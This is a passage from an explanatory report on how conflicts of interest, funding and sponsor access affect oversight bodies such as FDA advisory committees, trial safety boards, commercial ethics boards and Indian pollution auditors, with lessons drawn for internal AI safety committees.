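Both research teams had some connection to the dispute. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure, and the FDA commissioned the study by Ackerley and colleagues. Their figures are so similar that either team's allegiance is unlikely to have affected them much. The teams differ more in emphasis. Lurie and colleagues point out that nobody would tolerate a 10 percent bias in a jury, while Ackerley and colleagues stress that advisers did not tend to vote in their own financial interests.

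### Ties to one company and ties to several

Unlike these two studies, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) separated advisers who had ties only to the sponsor from those who also had ties to its competitors. It also used far more data, covering 15,739 votes on individual questions, cast by 1,379 advisers at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011.

Advisers with ties only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with advisers who had no ties. If an adviser without ties had a 50 percent chance of voting for the sponsor, an adviser with a tie to the sponsor alone would have a 60 percent chance. For advisers with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors, the odds ratio was 1.16, which was not statistically distinguishable from no effect. The difference was largest for people who sat on advisory boards for the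 sponsor alone, whose odds were almost five times as high. That would turn a 50 percent chance into 83 percent.

The pattern also appeared for other kinds of tie. According to the Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014), advisers who owned part of the sponsor or were paid to speak for it were more likely to vote in its favour, but only if they had such ties to the sponsor alone. Advisers who received honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to support the sponsor than advisers with no ties.

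One possible reason is that an adviser paid by several rivals has no clear side to take. Another is that the most respected experts are sought by several companies and have the most to lose from looking biased. We can't tell from the votes which explanation is right. We also can't tell whether the money caused the difference, because a company is likely to invite people onto its advisory board who already think well of its products. The advisory-board figure may also rest on few people, since the Milbank Memorial Fund doesn't list that tie among the most common.

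Other studies' results are less clear. *Characteristics and conflicts of interest* (Khan, Elsolh and colleagues, 2021) found no significant link between conflicts and votes on the FDA's committee for gastrointestinal drugs. However, only 33 of the 476 votes examined came from advisers with a tie to the sponsor, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found that conflicts were weakly linked to voting for approval under the FDA's narrow measure of conflicts, but that advisers with conflicts were significantly *less* likely to vote for approval under a broader measure.

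In *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies and judged the evidence about committee members to be mixed. The evidence was much more consistent for members of the public who speak at the meetings, where those with financial conflicts had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. The FDA doesn't screen these speakers the way it screens its advisers, and sponsors sometimes pay to fly them in, so much of this difference probably arises because companies find people who already like the drug. A committee that considers only its own members' finances could still hear very one-sided testimony.

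Pham-Kanter's study is the most informative because it has the most votes and separates ties that the earlier studies mixed together. It suggests that people tied only to the sponsor lean moderately in the sponsor's favour. A leaning of that size can change the result of a close vote, though it will rarely change a lopsided one. At a 2005 meeting on three drugs called COX-2 inhibitors, 93 percent of the votes from advisers who had consulted for the makers favoured the drugs, against 56 percent of the votes from advisers without conflicts. Without the conflicted advisers, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three off the market. Newspapers picked out that meeting because it was so striking, so it is weak evidence about the average meeting. But close votes are likely to involve the products whose safety is most in doubt.

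### The VIGOR safety board

A well-known dispute about a DSMB also involves a COX-2 inhibitor, rofecoxib. Merck sold rofecoxib as the painkiller Vioxx until 2004, when it withdrew the drug amid growing evidence that it caused heart attacks. In 1999, Merck was comparing Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in a trial called VIGOR. It appointed Michael Weinblatt, a rheumatologist, to chair the trial's five-member DSMB.

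Weinblatt and his wife owned about $73,000 of Merck stock when he became chair, according to an investigation by the US broadcaster NPR that the blog post *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest* (2006) quotes at length. He listed the shares on a disclosure form that he filled out on 7 February 2000, according to NPR's chronology of the drug, *Timeline* (2007). The board had held its last meeting in December 1999. If this was his first declaration of the shares, it came too late for anyone to act on it. A second member, David Bjorkman, told NPR that he hadn't spoken for Merck while on the board, but then checked his records and found that he had given presentations for its speakers bureau in the summer of 1999.

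As the trial went on, the board saw a widening gap in adverse events between patients on Vioxx and those on naproxen. At its December meeting, it decided that the heart problems were not serious enough to stop the trial, but it asked Merck to analyse them as soon as possible. Merck wanted to wait. When Weinblatt insisted, the company offered to analyse only the heart problems reported at least a month before the trial ended, and he agreed. As a result, the published paper left out three of the 20 heart attacks among Vioxx patients.

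In Pharm Exec's *thought leader scientific expression*, an investigator named Schnitzer gives a different account, saying that the board chose the cut-off date itself. He had run trials of all the major COX-2 drugs and was then working on trials for a company that had recently made a deal with Merck, so he wasn't disinterested either.

In March 2000, while some patients in the trial were still taking their drugs, Weinblatt signed a new contract to advise Merck for 12 days over two years at $5,000 a day. He told NPR that the board had already finished its work and that he had always used his independent medical judgement.

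The board had a medical reason to hesitate before stopping the trial. Patients took either Vioxx or naproxen, so the difference in heart attacks between the two groups could have meant that Vioxx was causing them, that naproxen was preventing them, or both. The board said it couldn't tell which. Several experts told NPR that, in retrospect, the board should have stopped the trial, and one of them, Curt Furberg, replied that there was no evidence that naproxen had a protective effect. That is a serious criticism of the board's reasoning, but people with no Merck stock could have reasoned the same way, so the decision doesn't show that the chair was protecting his investment in the company.

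Other details make it hard to blame the shares. NPR described financial ties for only two of the board's five members. Weinblatt pushed Merck to do an analysis it wanted to put off, which we would not expect from someone trying to protect its share price. The consulting contract came after the decision, so it could have influenced him only if he had been hoping for it. A Merck employee attended the board's private discussions, and that might have affected the members whether or not they owned shares. To know what difference the ties made, we would need to see what a board without them would have done with the same data.

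The ties did some damage whatever the answer. Ellenberg notes that the revelation surely added to many people's belief, "fairly or unfairly", that the chair had not examined the safety data as rigorously as he otherwise would have. Merck could have avoided much of this damage by requiring the chair to sell his shares before the trial and to take no new work from the company until it ended. The board would have kept its rheumatologist unless he had refused these conditions.

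### Whether strict rules leave too few experts

Excluding people for their financial ties can deprive a committee of expertise, just as excluding insiders can, because companies tend to hire the best people. David DeMets, a statistician with 30 years' experience on DSMBs, agrees in NPR's *Q&A* (2006) that a sponsor's employees should not serve, but warns that demanding absolute separation might not be good for patients either. After Lurie's study came out, a commentator who sometimes consulted for industry said in the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* that top scholars without conflicts are always hard to find.

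Keeping out members with conflicts can deprive a committee of expertise it needs. When an FDA committee met to consider whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar was harming people's hearts, no cardiologist took part, partly because the committee's only one had a conflict.

In *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees*, a 2007 study for the FDA, Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta scored 124 committee members on their publications, citations and years of experience. Members who had needed a conflict-of-interest waiver averaged 0.40 on the resulting index, against 0.31 for the others. The difference is real, but scores are higher for people with long careers or in busy fields, and the index can't show who understands a particular drug best.

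They then looked for people who could replace 17 members with waivers, and found 70 candidates who scored at least as well as the average member with a waiver. Many of these candidates would probably have needed waivers too. The researchers concluded that the chances of assembling a panel without conflicts were speculative. That seems a little pessimistic with about four candidates for each seat, but the researchers didn't ask any of them whether they were willing to serve.

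Among members with waivers, expertise was practically unrelated to the amount of money involved, which had a median of $14,500. This suggests that a committee could bar only people with large financial interests and lose little expertise compared with barring everyone who has any interest.

The FDA's later experience shows that committees can operate with few waivers for conflicted experts, even when the agency is free to grant more. Congress capped the number of waivers in 2007 and removed the cap in 2012. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, reports that between zero and almost 4 percent of meeting participants received waivers each fiscal year from 2015 to 2024. At 17 recent meetings of the committees that review opioids, the agency issued 496 invitations to members, recorded 15 recusals and granted one waiver.

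The need for waivers seems to vary by field. Between mid-2018 and late 2024, the FDA's cancer drug committee received 24 waivers, while nine other drug committees received none. The cancer committee may have met more often, but some fields may also have fewer experts without financial ties. AI safety could be one of these fields, since the people who know most about a company's most advanced models probably work there or at a competitor.

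Excluding members with conflicts can leave a committee able to operate but with less expertise. Cooper and Golec found that after a law in effect excluded advisers with conflicts, the average expertise of committee members fell sharply. Votes to approve drugs increased, the opposite of what most supporters of exclusion would expect. This is the most direct evidence on exclusion, and it should make designers less confident that a committee without conflicts will be stricter. However, the study compares two periods, and the drugs may have been better in the second. A committee that approves more drugs is also not necessarily making more mistakes.

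### Fitting the remedy to the committee

Recusal suits an IRB because the board reviews studies from many sponsors. A member who owns shares in one drug company can leave the room for that company's study and judge the others. The FDA's practice of recusing people meeting by meeting works for the same reason. A DSMB usually monitors a single trial, so a member who is recused because of a conflict with the sponsor has nothing left to do.

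An internal AI safety committee is closer to a DSMB, because all of its decisions concern the same company. If the company pays its staff partly in shares, every employee on the committee has an ownership interest in it and probably in none of its rivals. In Pham-Kanter's study, this kind of tie was associated with more favourable votes. Applying that finding to employees' votes on AI models is an inference, and the size of the effect could be quite different. But recusing these members whenever the company's finances were at stake would keep them out of nearly every decision, and disclosure would tell the other members only what they already knew.

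The company therefore has to choose between barring shareholders from voting and accepting their conflict. One compromise is to let conflicted experts speak but not vote. In a survey reported in Citeline's *Current, Former US FDA Advisory Committee Members' Reform Idea*, two thirds of current and former FDA committee members supported this. It would have let the cardiologist join the discussion of muraglitazar. However, a persuasive expert could still influence several members' votes. The IRB rule is stricter, since conflicted members may speak only when asked. No study seems to have compared the two arrangements.

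The FDA votes give no strong reason to exclude outside experts who consult for several AI companies, though a committee should probably still ask candidates whether their only ties are to the company it oversees, and about any recent or promised work. It should also ask who funds an outsider's employer. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the FDA has paid less attention to members who speak for patients and consumers, some of whom are active in advocacy groups that drug companies fund. A researcher from a non-profit that depends on an AI company's donations could be in a similar position without owning any shares.

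## Deciding who selects and pays the committee

Screening members for financial ties does not address how the committee itself is funded. Commercial IRBs are separate from the research institutions, but their income comes from fees, mostly paid by the sponsors whose trials they review. These IRBs review a large part of American drug research.

We don't know whether this makes them lenient. Nobody seems to have shown that commercial IRBs approve studies that university boards would refuse, but when researchers asked to study commercial IRBs, most declined. The best evidence that selection and payment matter is a randomised experiment with pollution auditors in India. The auditors reported far more honestly once the factories they inspected no longer chose or paid them, although the experiment changed other things at the same time.

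### How a commercial IRB gets its work

Angela Bowen, an endocrinologist, formed the first independent ethics panel, the Western Institutional Review Board, in Olympia, Washington. She charged fees for reviews and used local doctors, lawyers and other experts as reviewers, according to *How private equity oversees the ethics of drug research*, an October 2025 New York Times investigation. Commercial boards still work in much the same way. A trial's sponsor usually picks the board, sends it the study plan and consent form, and pays for the review. The board has the same duties and powers as a university's IRB.

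If a board rejects a study, the sponsor can revise it, drop it or try another board. As the think tank IFP points out, federal rules let researchers use any compliant board, not just their own institution's IRB, if the institution signs an agreement to rely on it. This makes possible the "IRB shopping" that Klitzman's interviewees described.

A board is paid for its review whether or not it approves the study, so it needn't lose money by refusing one. But a refusal could lead the sponsor to take its later studies elsewhere. The sponsor could also leave because the board is slower than its competitors or asks for more changes.

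Investigators at universities, by contrast, often have little choice but to use the university's own board. IFP calls them "captive users" and sees this as one reason slow boards stay slow. But having captive users also helps a board stay independent, because it won't lose work if investigators dislike it, whether they dislike it for being careful or for being badly run.

Speed is the main attraction of commercial boards. For *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), GAO interviewed officials at six independent boards and five institutional ones. Two of the independent boards reported taking about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two of the institutional boards reported about 18 weeks. The sample is tiny, but other sources also describe institutional boards as slower.

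The speed of commercial boards shows that their customers are paying for fast reviews, but it is poor evidence that the boards are lax. Commercial boards often meet at least weekly, and can pay their members and hire more staff, while most members of institutional boards are volunteers with other jobs. Some university boards also spend time trying to improve a study's design, which goes beyond checking whether the study will harm anyone.

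### How the market came down to two firms

GAO reported that independent IRBs reviewed 25 percent of research in 2012 and 48 percent in 2021. These widely quoted figures cover only studies of drugs and biological products that need an investigational new drug application, which a sponsor files with the FDA before testing an unapproved drug on people. They exclude medical devices and most other research on human subjects. Investigators submit the data voluntarily. GAO counts a board as independent if it is not affiliated with an organisation that conducts or sponsors research, whether or not the board makes a profit.

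The last year of the series may also exaggerate the trend. In 2020 university boards still had the larger share, 48 percent compared with 41 percent for independent boards. FDA officials told GAO that pandemic restrictions on universities and hospitals may have reduced the number of trials their boards reviewed in 2020 and 2021. But the independent boards' share had been rising for years before the pandemic, so the pandemic can't explain most of the growth.

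In 2020 Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's medical centre, put the for-profit boards' share of US drug and device trials higher, at about 70 percent. This doesn't contradict GAO's figure because the two estimates cover different sets of trials.

Part of the growth came from the drug industry, which was paying for more trials and wanted quicker answers. Government policy also contributed. In 1981 the FDA began to require IRB review for research outside institutions, including in doctors' private offices, and those doctors had no board of their own. Later policies encouraged large trials to use one board for all their sites, and independent boards had more experience in that role.

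The number of independent boards fell while their share of reviews grew. Thirty-one organisations were registered as running them in April 2021, but GAO estimated that only 19 still ran them by the time of its review. Private equity firms, which buy companies to sell them later at a profit, drove much of the consolidation. Western merged with a competitor, Copernicus, in 2012 to form WCG, which has since bought four more boards. Advarra formed through another merger in 2017 and has since bought three. Together the two companies accounted for about 92 percent of the research that independent boards reviewed in 2021, or roughly 44 percent of all the research in GAO's data.

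Consolidation has an uncertain effect on independence. A sponsor unhappy with one of the two big firms has fewer alternatives than it would have had in 2005, which should make it easier for a board to say no. But a company that owns a large share of the market and wants to sell it at a good price has a lot of revenue to protect.

GAO asked 11 experts about private investment in review boards. One said that boards with private equity backing had well-trained staff and good resources, which made people trust their reviews. Most were concerned that an emphasis on profit or speed might have made such boards less attentive to the potential harm to participants. Three thought for-profit boards might be more inclined to approve a study, and do it quickly, to satisfy a client. GAO says these 11 experts' views can't be generalized to other experts.

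The senators who had asked for the report described it in stronger terms. A press release from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, *Government Watchdog Report Reveals Conflicts of Interest and Flawed Oversight* (2023), said the private equity "takeover" had worsened both conflicts of interest and gaps in oversight. GAO had reported that many people worried about this, but had not found that it had happened.

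### A sponsor whose parent owns part of the board

The New York Times found a sponsor with much closer ties to its review board than an ordinary fee creates. In late 2019 Novo Holdings, the parent company of the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk, invested in WCG alongside two private equity firms. Two Novo Holdings officials took seats on WCG's corporate board, and WCG's former chief executive joined Novo's advisory board.

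Novo Nordisk used WCG for 17 drug trials between 2012 and the investment. It used WCG for at least 46 in roughly the next six years, an increase from about two a year to nearly eight. Most of these trials tested new uses for semaglutide, the main ingredient in the diabetes drug Ozempic.

The investment may have had little to do with the increase. Novo was looking for new uses for its best-selling drug at the time, and sponsors in general were sending more of their trials to commercial boards. To separate these explanations, we would need to know how many of Novo's trials went to other boards before and after 2019, but Novo doesn't disclose which boards it selects.

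There is also no evidence that WCG treated Novo's studies leniently. The reviews are confidential, so the Times could establish that the tie existed but not whether it influenced them. Several bioethicists told the newspaper they were concerned, and Sarah Babb, a sociologist who has studied the boards, said the arrangement sounded like "a grave conflict of interest". That seems a fair description of the relationship, whether or not it affected any review.

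Advarra has a similar tie through one of its owners. In 2018, the private equity firm Blackstone bought Clarus, a company that funded drug trials. Four years later, Blackstone and another fund took a majority stake in Advarra. The Times found that Advarra had reviewed trials of at least 10 drugs in the Clarus portfolio.

WCG declined to answer questions about clients or internal matters. In a 2021 filing for a planned share sale, it had denied having a conflict of interest and said its commercial interests were separate from its ethics reviews. It had also warned investors in that filing that regulators might argue that selling other services to a client compromised the integrity of the reviews. WCG earns more from those services, such as designing trials and finding volunteers, than from reviewing studies. Novo said it expected all its partners to meet strict regulatory and ethical standards.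 Blackstone said it made no operational decisions for the drug companies, and Advarra said Blackstone had never tried to influence a review.

Four former Advarra employees also told the Times about pressure to process consent forms faster, and three of them said there were quotas. One said staff could earn a bonus for exceeding a certain number. Advarra denied imposing quotas or paying bonuses based on volume or speed. The employees' accounts support each other, but they come from a small and possibly disgruntled group, and editing consent forms isn't the same job as voting on a study.

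John Ennever, a former vice president at Western, said that after the private equity firm Arsenal bought the company in 2012, it laid off 30 percent of the workforce and replaced outside members of the review panels with Western employees. Arsenal declined to comment. If Ennever is right, people whose jobs depended on the company's revenue replaced members whose main income came from elsewhere. The US membership rule allows this as long as each panel keeps one unaffiliated member.

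### One board for a whole trial

The US government seems to have made no official response to the Times investigation by mid-2026. Its main plan for IRBs that year aimed instead to make trials start sooner. HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), published in June, says the FDA is considering a rule that would require a single IRB to review each multi-site trial. At present, each site in a trial without federal funding may ask its own board to review the same plan. HHS argues that this duplication delays trials without a corresponding benefit to participants.

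The idea dates back to FDA's proposed rule *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022), and federally funded research mostly works this way already. The rule was still a proposal in July 2026, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) notes that a final rule could take more than a year.

HHS's section on IRB reform doesn't discuss who owns or pays the boards, but a single-IRB rule would make both questions more important. When 30 hospitals each review a trial, a lenient board affects one hospital, and a strict board elsewhere may spot what it missed. When one board reviews the trial for all 30, whoever selects that board chooses the trial's only ethics review. Ropes & Gray says institutions would still have to settle how to select the board, among other questions.

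### The argument over the incentive to approve

Bioethicists were worrying about fees long before private equity arrived. In 2000, Trudo Lemmens and Benjamin Freedman wrote about conflicts of interest in commercial review boards in *Ethics Review for Sale?* *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*, a policy brief from the American foundation Arnold Ventures, cites the article on the point that the rules require risks to participants to be "reasonable" in relation to the expected benefits, but leave board members to decide what is reasonable. Fees might matter partly because a board that wants to keep a client can resolve every doubtful case in the client's favour without breaking a rule, and an inspector who checks its paperwork would find nothing wrong.

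Holly Fernandez Lynch and Stephen Rosenfeld made a more specific case against private equity in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2020. As Penn Medicine summarises it, they accept that every IRB faces pressure to move quickly, but argue that for-profit boards also have commercial goals and that private equity adds investors who want a rapid return. A private equity firm had hired Rosenfeld to run Western and asked him to leave after two years, so he has unusual knowledge of how such a board works, and possibly a grievance.

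They propose independent non-profit boards large enough to work efficiently and employ full-time expert reviewers. These boards would have no investors, and so no ties to drug companies through them. Non-profit status alone wouldn't remove the dependence on clients, because a board funded by sponsors' fees still has to keep enough of those sponsors happy to pay its staff.

Defenders of commercial boards can point out that universities also earn money from the trials they run, and may own shares in the sponsor or receive gifts from it. A university's IRB members work for the institution that gets the money, and they may also know the investigator personally, which a reviewer at a distant company probably doesn't. Moving a review from a university to a commercial board replaces one kind of dependence with another, and it isn't obvious which is worse.

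Both kinds of board try to protect their members from these pressures, although GAO found that federal rules don't require boards to manage their organisation's conflicts of interest. Some independent boards bar members from owning shares in the company and keep business staff out of meetings. Some university boards exclude the officials responsible for bringing in research money. These precautions can stop a sales manager from pressuring a reviewer, but the reviewer can still know who the company's biggest clients are. Some experts told GAO there was no evidence that such practices led to more ethical decisions.

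The defenders also reply that no head-to-head comparison shows that commercial boards do worse reviews, which appears to be true. The evidence against commercial boards consists mostly of single cases. In GAO's undercover test, one of three independent boards approved a fictitious medical device. Copernicus, a commercial board, received 83 notices of protocol violations in research on the antibiotic Ketek and failed to inform the FDA, as its chief executive acknowledged to Congress in 2008. Neither case included a university board for comparison.

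A more recent case shows why a comparison is necessary. Advarra approved a drug trial that planned not to tell volunteers when genetic tests showed they had a high risk of brain injury from the drug. Two of the 274 high-risk volunteers died, and more than 100 others had bleeding or swelling in the brain. Advarra told the Times that ethics panels outside the United States had also approved the plan. If other panels made the same decision, Advarra's dependence on fees is a less convincing explanation for it, though their approval does not justify the decision.

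Advarra also said it had recommended changes to the vast majority of the studies it reviewed. We can learn little from this without the same figure for university boards and some idea of how much the changes mattered. A board can ask for changes to every consent form without ever questioning whether a trial should go ahead.

### Commercial boards that declined to take part in research

The comparison is missing partly because commercial boards have been reluctant to let researchers study them. *When IRBs Say No to Participating in Research about Single IRBs* (Klitzman, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2020) describes an attempt to observe and interview 49 boards that review trials on behalf of several sites. Of the 30 commercial boards, 23 declined to take part in any way, including the four largest. Only six of the 19 academic and government boards declined, a difference that is very unlikely to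 be due to chance.

Several administrators at commercial boards were interested in taking part but needed permission from the company's owners, who refused because they saw no business advantage in it. That is an ordinary reason to turn down unpaid work, and it doesn't imply that the owners had something to hide. But in these cases the owners, rather than the people who run the reviews, decided whether outsiders could examine them.

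Only five of the 19 academic and government boards let the researchers watch a meeting, compared with five of the 30 commercial boards, and that difference could easily be chance. The other participating boards agreed only to interviews, and nearly all of them were academic or governmental. So the study is good evidence that commercial boards are less willing than other boards to talk to researchers, but much weaker evidence that their meetings are more secret.

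Senators have also had trouble getting information from commercial boards. They wrote to WCG and Advarra in 2019 and considered the answers inadequate, so they asked GAO to investigate, according to a statement republished by InsuranceNewsNet. These difficulties make the lack of evidence against commercial boards less reassuring than if researchers had looked closely and found no problems.

### Changing who picks and pays: pollution auditors in Gujarat

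The strongest evidence on selection and payment comes from outside medicine. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily must have an environmental audit every year. Each factory hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator.

The system had formal safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories often paid less for an audit than it would have cost to take the measurements, which suggests that auditors were skipping some of them.

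Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. The experiment included all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to use private auditors. Half of them, chosen at random, entered a scheme that made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
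- The auditor's fee came from a central fund. It was a flat amount, set in advance, that covered the cost of measuring and left a modest profit.
- A separate technical agency repeated a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if the backchecks showed that their readings were accurate.

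The researchers also ordered backchecks at a sample of the plants that kept the old system, to check the auditors' reports. Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Under the new scheme, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent.

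Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and the result held when the researchers compared each auditor's reports across the two. The scheme therefore changed how individual auditors behaved, rather than just bringing in more honest ones.

A survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was also lower in the scheme's plants, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). The reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. Few studies of oversight trace a change's effects on both what reviewers report and how much harm occurs, and this one did so with random assignment.

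The experiment doesn't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the scheme got all of them. Perhaps the backchecks mattered most, and auditors subject to them would have reported honestly even to a client who paid them. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that the accuracy bonus had a separate effect in the second year, but that evidence doesn't come from the random assignment. A designer who copied the central payment but left out the backchecks would be using an arrangement the experiment didn't test.

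An expert committee's work is also very different from an auditor's. A second person can check a pollution reading by measuring again, but no measurement can settle whether the risks of a drug trial are reasonable, and a second committee that disagrees with the first might be the one that is wrong. The auditors were also very dishonest to begin with, so there was a lot of room for improvement. If IRB members already try to judge studies fairly, changing who pays them would probably make less difference.

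Certificates, rotation and the threat of punishment were not enough while the client chose and paid the auditor, and that finding does carry over. A similar experiment with IRBs would be feasible, but no one appears to have tried it. Experimenters could assign studies at random among qualified boards, pay the boards from a common fund and have a second board review a sample without seeing the first board's decisions.

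### What an AI company could change

An AI company will always fund its own internal safety committee, so it has to decide how much control over the committee comes with that funding. The worst arrangement would be to let the team that wants to release a model choose its reviewers and pay them from its own budget, as the factories in Gujarat did with their auditors. Instead, the company's board of directors could appoint members for fixed terms and set the committee's budget before anyone knows which models it will review. This is an inference from evidence on fees and audits, since no study seems to have tested it on internal committees.

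A company should also prevent its own version of IRB shopping. If the committee puts a hold on a model, the team shouldn't be able to take it to other reviewers and use whichever answer it prefers. A second opinion can be useful, but the committee or the directors should request it, and both opinions should stay on the record.

The Gujarat scheme applies most directly to the tests a committee relies on. For example, a second team can re-measure how often a model helps with dangerous requests. A company could keep a list of qualified outside testers, assign them to models at random for a fixed fee, and have someone else repeat a fifth of the tests without notice. Repeat tests can't settle whether the measured risk is low enough to release the model, which would remain a matter of judgement.

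In the experiment, factories had to accept the auditors assigned to them because a regulator had the power to close a plant that submitted no audit. This would be hard for a company to copy on its own. If it assigns its own reviewers at random, it can abandon the practice the first time it gets an unwelcome result, unless somebody outside the management can stop it.

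## Controlling what the committee sees and who is in the room

A committee that the company neither picks nor pays may still add very little if the company decides which results the committee sees and sends a manager to its meetings.

DSMBs have the most detailed rules on this problem. The rules protect the board from sponsor pressure and keep the results from people who could spoil the trial by knowing them. Practice often falls short of the rules. There is good testimony that a sponsor in the room can pressure a board, but much less evidence about whether boards decide differently when the sponsor stays out.

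### Why sponsors should not see interim results

A trial can go wrong if the people running it learn early which treatment is ahead. Doctors might stop recommending the trial to their patients, or the sponsor might change the design to suit the results.

Ellenberg gives an example of the second danger. Suppose a trial is testing whether a drug improves heart failure, and another study then reports that a related drug does little for heart failure but helps patients live longer. The sponsor may sensibly want to make survival its trial's main outcome. The change is legitimate if nobody making that choice knows the trial's results so far. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the sponsor made the change because of the other study or because survival already looked good in its own trial.

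A sponsor who can see a trial's results as they come in can choose to stop the trial when they look good. Early results vary a lot by chance, so anyone who looks often enough may see a benefit that isn't real. *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* (Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2010 review which found that trials stopped early for benefit exaggerated the effect by 29 percent, compared with trials of the same treatment that hadn't stopped early. The paper also mentions drotrecogin alfa, which reached the US market based on a trial stopped early for apparent benefit. A later trial found no significant benefit, and Eli Lilly withdrew the drug in 2011.

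Ellenberg reports that some statisticians think this worry is overblown. They argue that trials which stop early will obviously show larger effects, that the bias is small and correctable, and that it is hard to justify withholding a life-saving treatment just to measure its effect more precisely. These are reasonable arguments for early stopping under rules agreed in advance, but they don't justify letting the sponsor watch the results and choose when to stop.

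### One meeting, step by step

The procedure below comes mainly from the FDA's 2024 draft guidance and *Recommendations for data monitoring committees from the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative* (Calis, Archdeacon and colleagues, 2017). *Recommendations for data monitoring committees* draws on a survey of 143 DSMB members and organisers, focus groups and a two-day meeting of experts. Both documents offer the opinions of experienced people, and neither tests whether the steps work.

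Before the first patient joins, the board and the sponsor agree a charter that sets out when the board will meet, what data it will see and who may attend. The board also approves blank versions of the tables it will receive. Settling these points early prevents anyone from changing the procedure once they know how the results are trending.

Each report to the committee includes only results up to a set date before the meeting, called the **data cut**. *Data and Safety Monitoring Board Best Practices in Clinical Trials* gives seven days after the cut as an example of a reasonable deadline for delivering the data. Fixing the date and deadline in advance makes it harder for a sponsor to hold back bad news until after the meeting. Cut-off dates also affect what the public learns. The one in the VIGOR trial kept three heart attacks out of the published paper.

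Calis and colleagues want the statisticians who serve the board to receive data between meetings as well. The board may occasionally need an extra analysis or an unscheduled meeting without the sponsor knowing. If the statisticians had to ask the sponsor for fresh data, the request itself would reveal that the board was worried.

In some trials, a separate committee decides whether each reported event, such as a heart attack, really was one. Its members don't know which treatment the patient received, so they can't apply a stricter test to one group than to the other. FDA advises against giving DSMB members this job because they know which treatment each patient received.

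**The report.** An independent statistician, who neither sits on the board nor helps run the trial, then prepares a two-part report. The open part contains pooled figures, such as recruitment and drop-out, and the sponsor receives a copy. The closed part compares the treatment groups and goes only to the board. It is not safe to share even if labels like A and B hide which group got the drug, because FDA treats any comparison by group as unmasked.

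Calis and colleagues add that the sponsor must not use its contract with the statisticians to limit which analyses they do. Otherwise the sponsor could block an analysis the board requests by refusing to pay for it.

The sponsor's representatives and the investigators can attend the first part of the meeting, called the open session. They can explain, for instance, why one hospital is losing patients, and tell the board about results from other studies. Without this session, the board would be well protected from the sponsor but might badly misread the trial. Calis and colleagues recommend limiting the sponsor's delegation to a few officials and meeting somewhere neutral, not in the sponsor's offices or in "lavish accommodations". They also want members to have little contact with the sponsor outside formal meetings.

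Only the members and the independent statistician then stay for the closed session. The board looks at benefits and harms together, because whether a side effect is tolerable depends on how much the drug helps. It usually needs less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. Keeping the sponsor out prevents a leak of the results and lets members voice doubts without a sponsor's representative arguing back or remembering who raised them.

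Calis and colleagues prefer the board to reach its recommendation by consensus and generally discourage voting. If members still disagree, the board can describe the disagreement to the sponsor without naming anyone. The recommendation should go to a senior group with authority to act, not to the team running the trial. That team often has the strongest interest in continuing and could spoil the trial if it learned too much.

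**What the sponsor learns.** The board usually recommends that the trial continue as designed, and the FDA says the written report can be as short as that one sentence. When the board recommends a change, it gives the sponsor its reasons and only the data the sponsor needs to decide. The board keeps separate minutes of its closed session, and the FDA can ask to see them after the trial ends.

Under the draft, the sponsor should also tell the FDA about every safety recommendation, including those about side effects too mild to count as serious. This gives the agency some chance of noticing if a sponsor ignores its board, but it relies on that same sponsor to report the recommendations.

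### Working out a secret result from pooled figures

The procedure does not completely separate open from closed information. Sponsors usually know the pooled results of their own trial, so one more number can be enough for them to work out which treatment is ahead.

*Survey of professional views on sharing interim results* (Borg Debono, Mbuagbaw and colleagues, 2018) illustrates two common measures with invented figures. In one example, 80 of 700 patients across both groups have died (11.4 percent). In the other, 15 of 250 patients on placebo have died (6 percent). If both figures came from the same trial, subtracting the second from the first would leave 65 deaths among 450 patients on the new drug (14.4 percent), more than twice the rate on placebo. A sponsor who already had the pooled figure would need only the placebo figure to discover that its drug might be killing people.

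In 2015, the researchers asked members of two professional societies for clinical trials and biostatistics which interim figures a DSMB should share with people outside the board. They received 371 replies, a 12 percent response rate, and only 202 were complete. Most respondents who gave their profession were statisticians.

About 64 percent of respondents would share the pooled event rate, usually with the trial's steering committee. About 63 percent would not share the placebo group's rate with anyone, and a similar majority would withhold the conditional power, the chance that the trial will succeed if the effect seen so far continues. More than a third would therefore give somebody outside the board a figure that can reveal the result.

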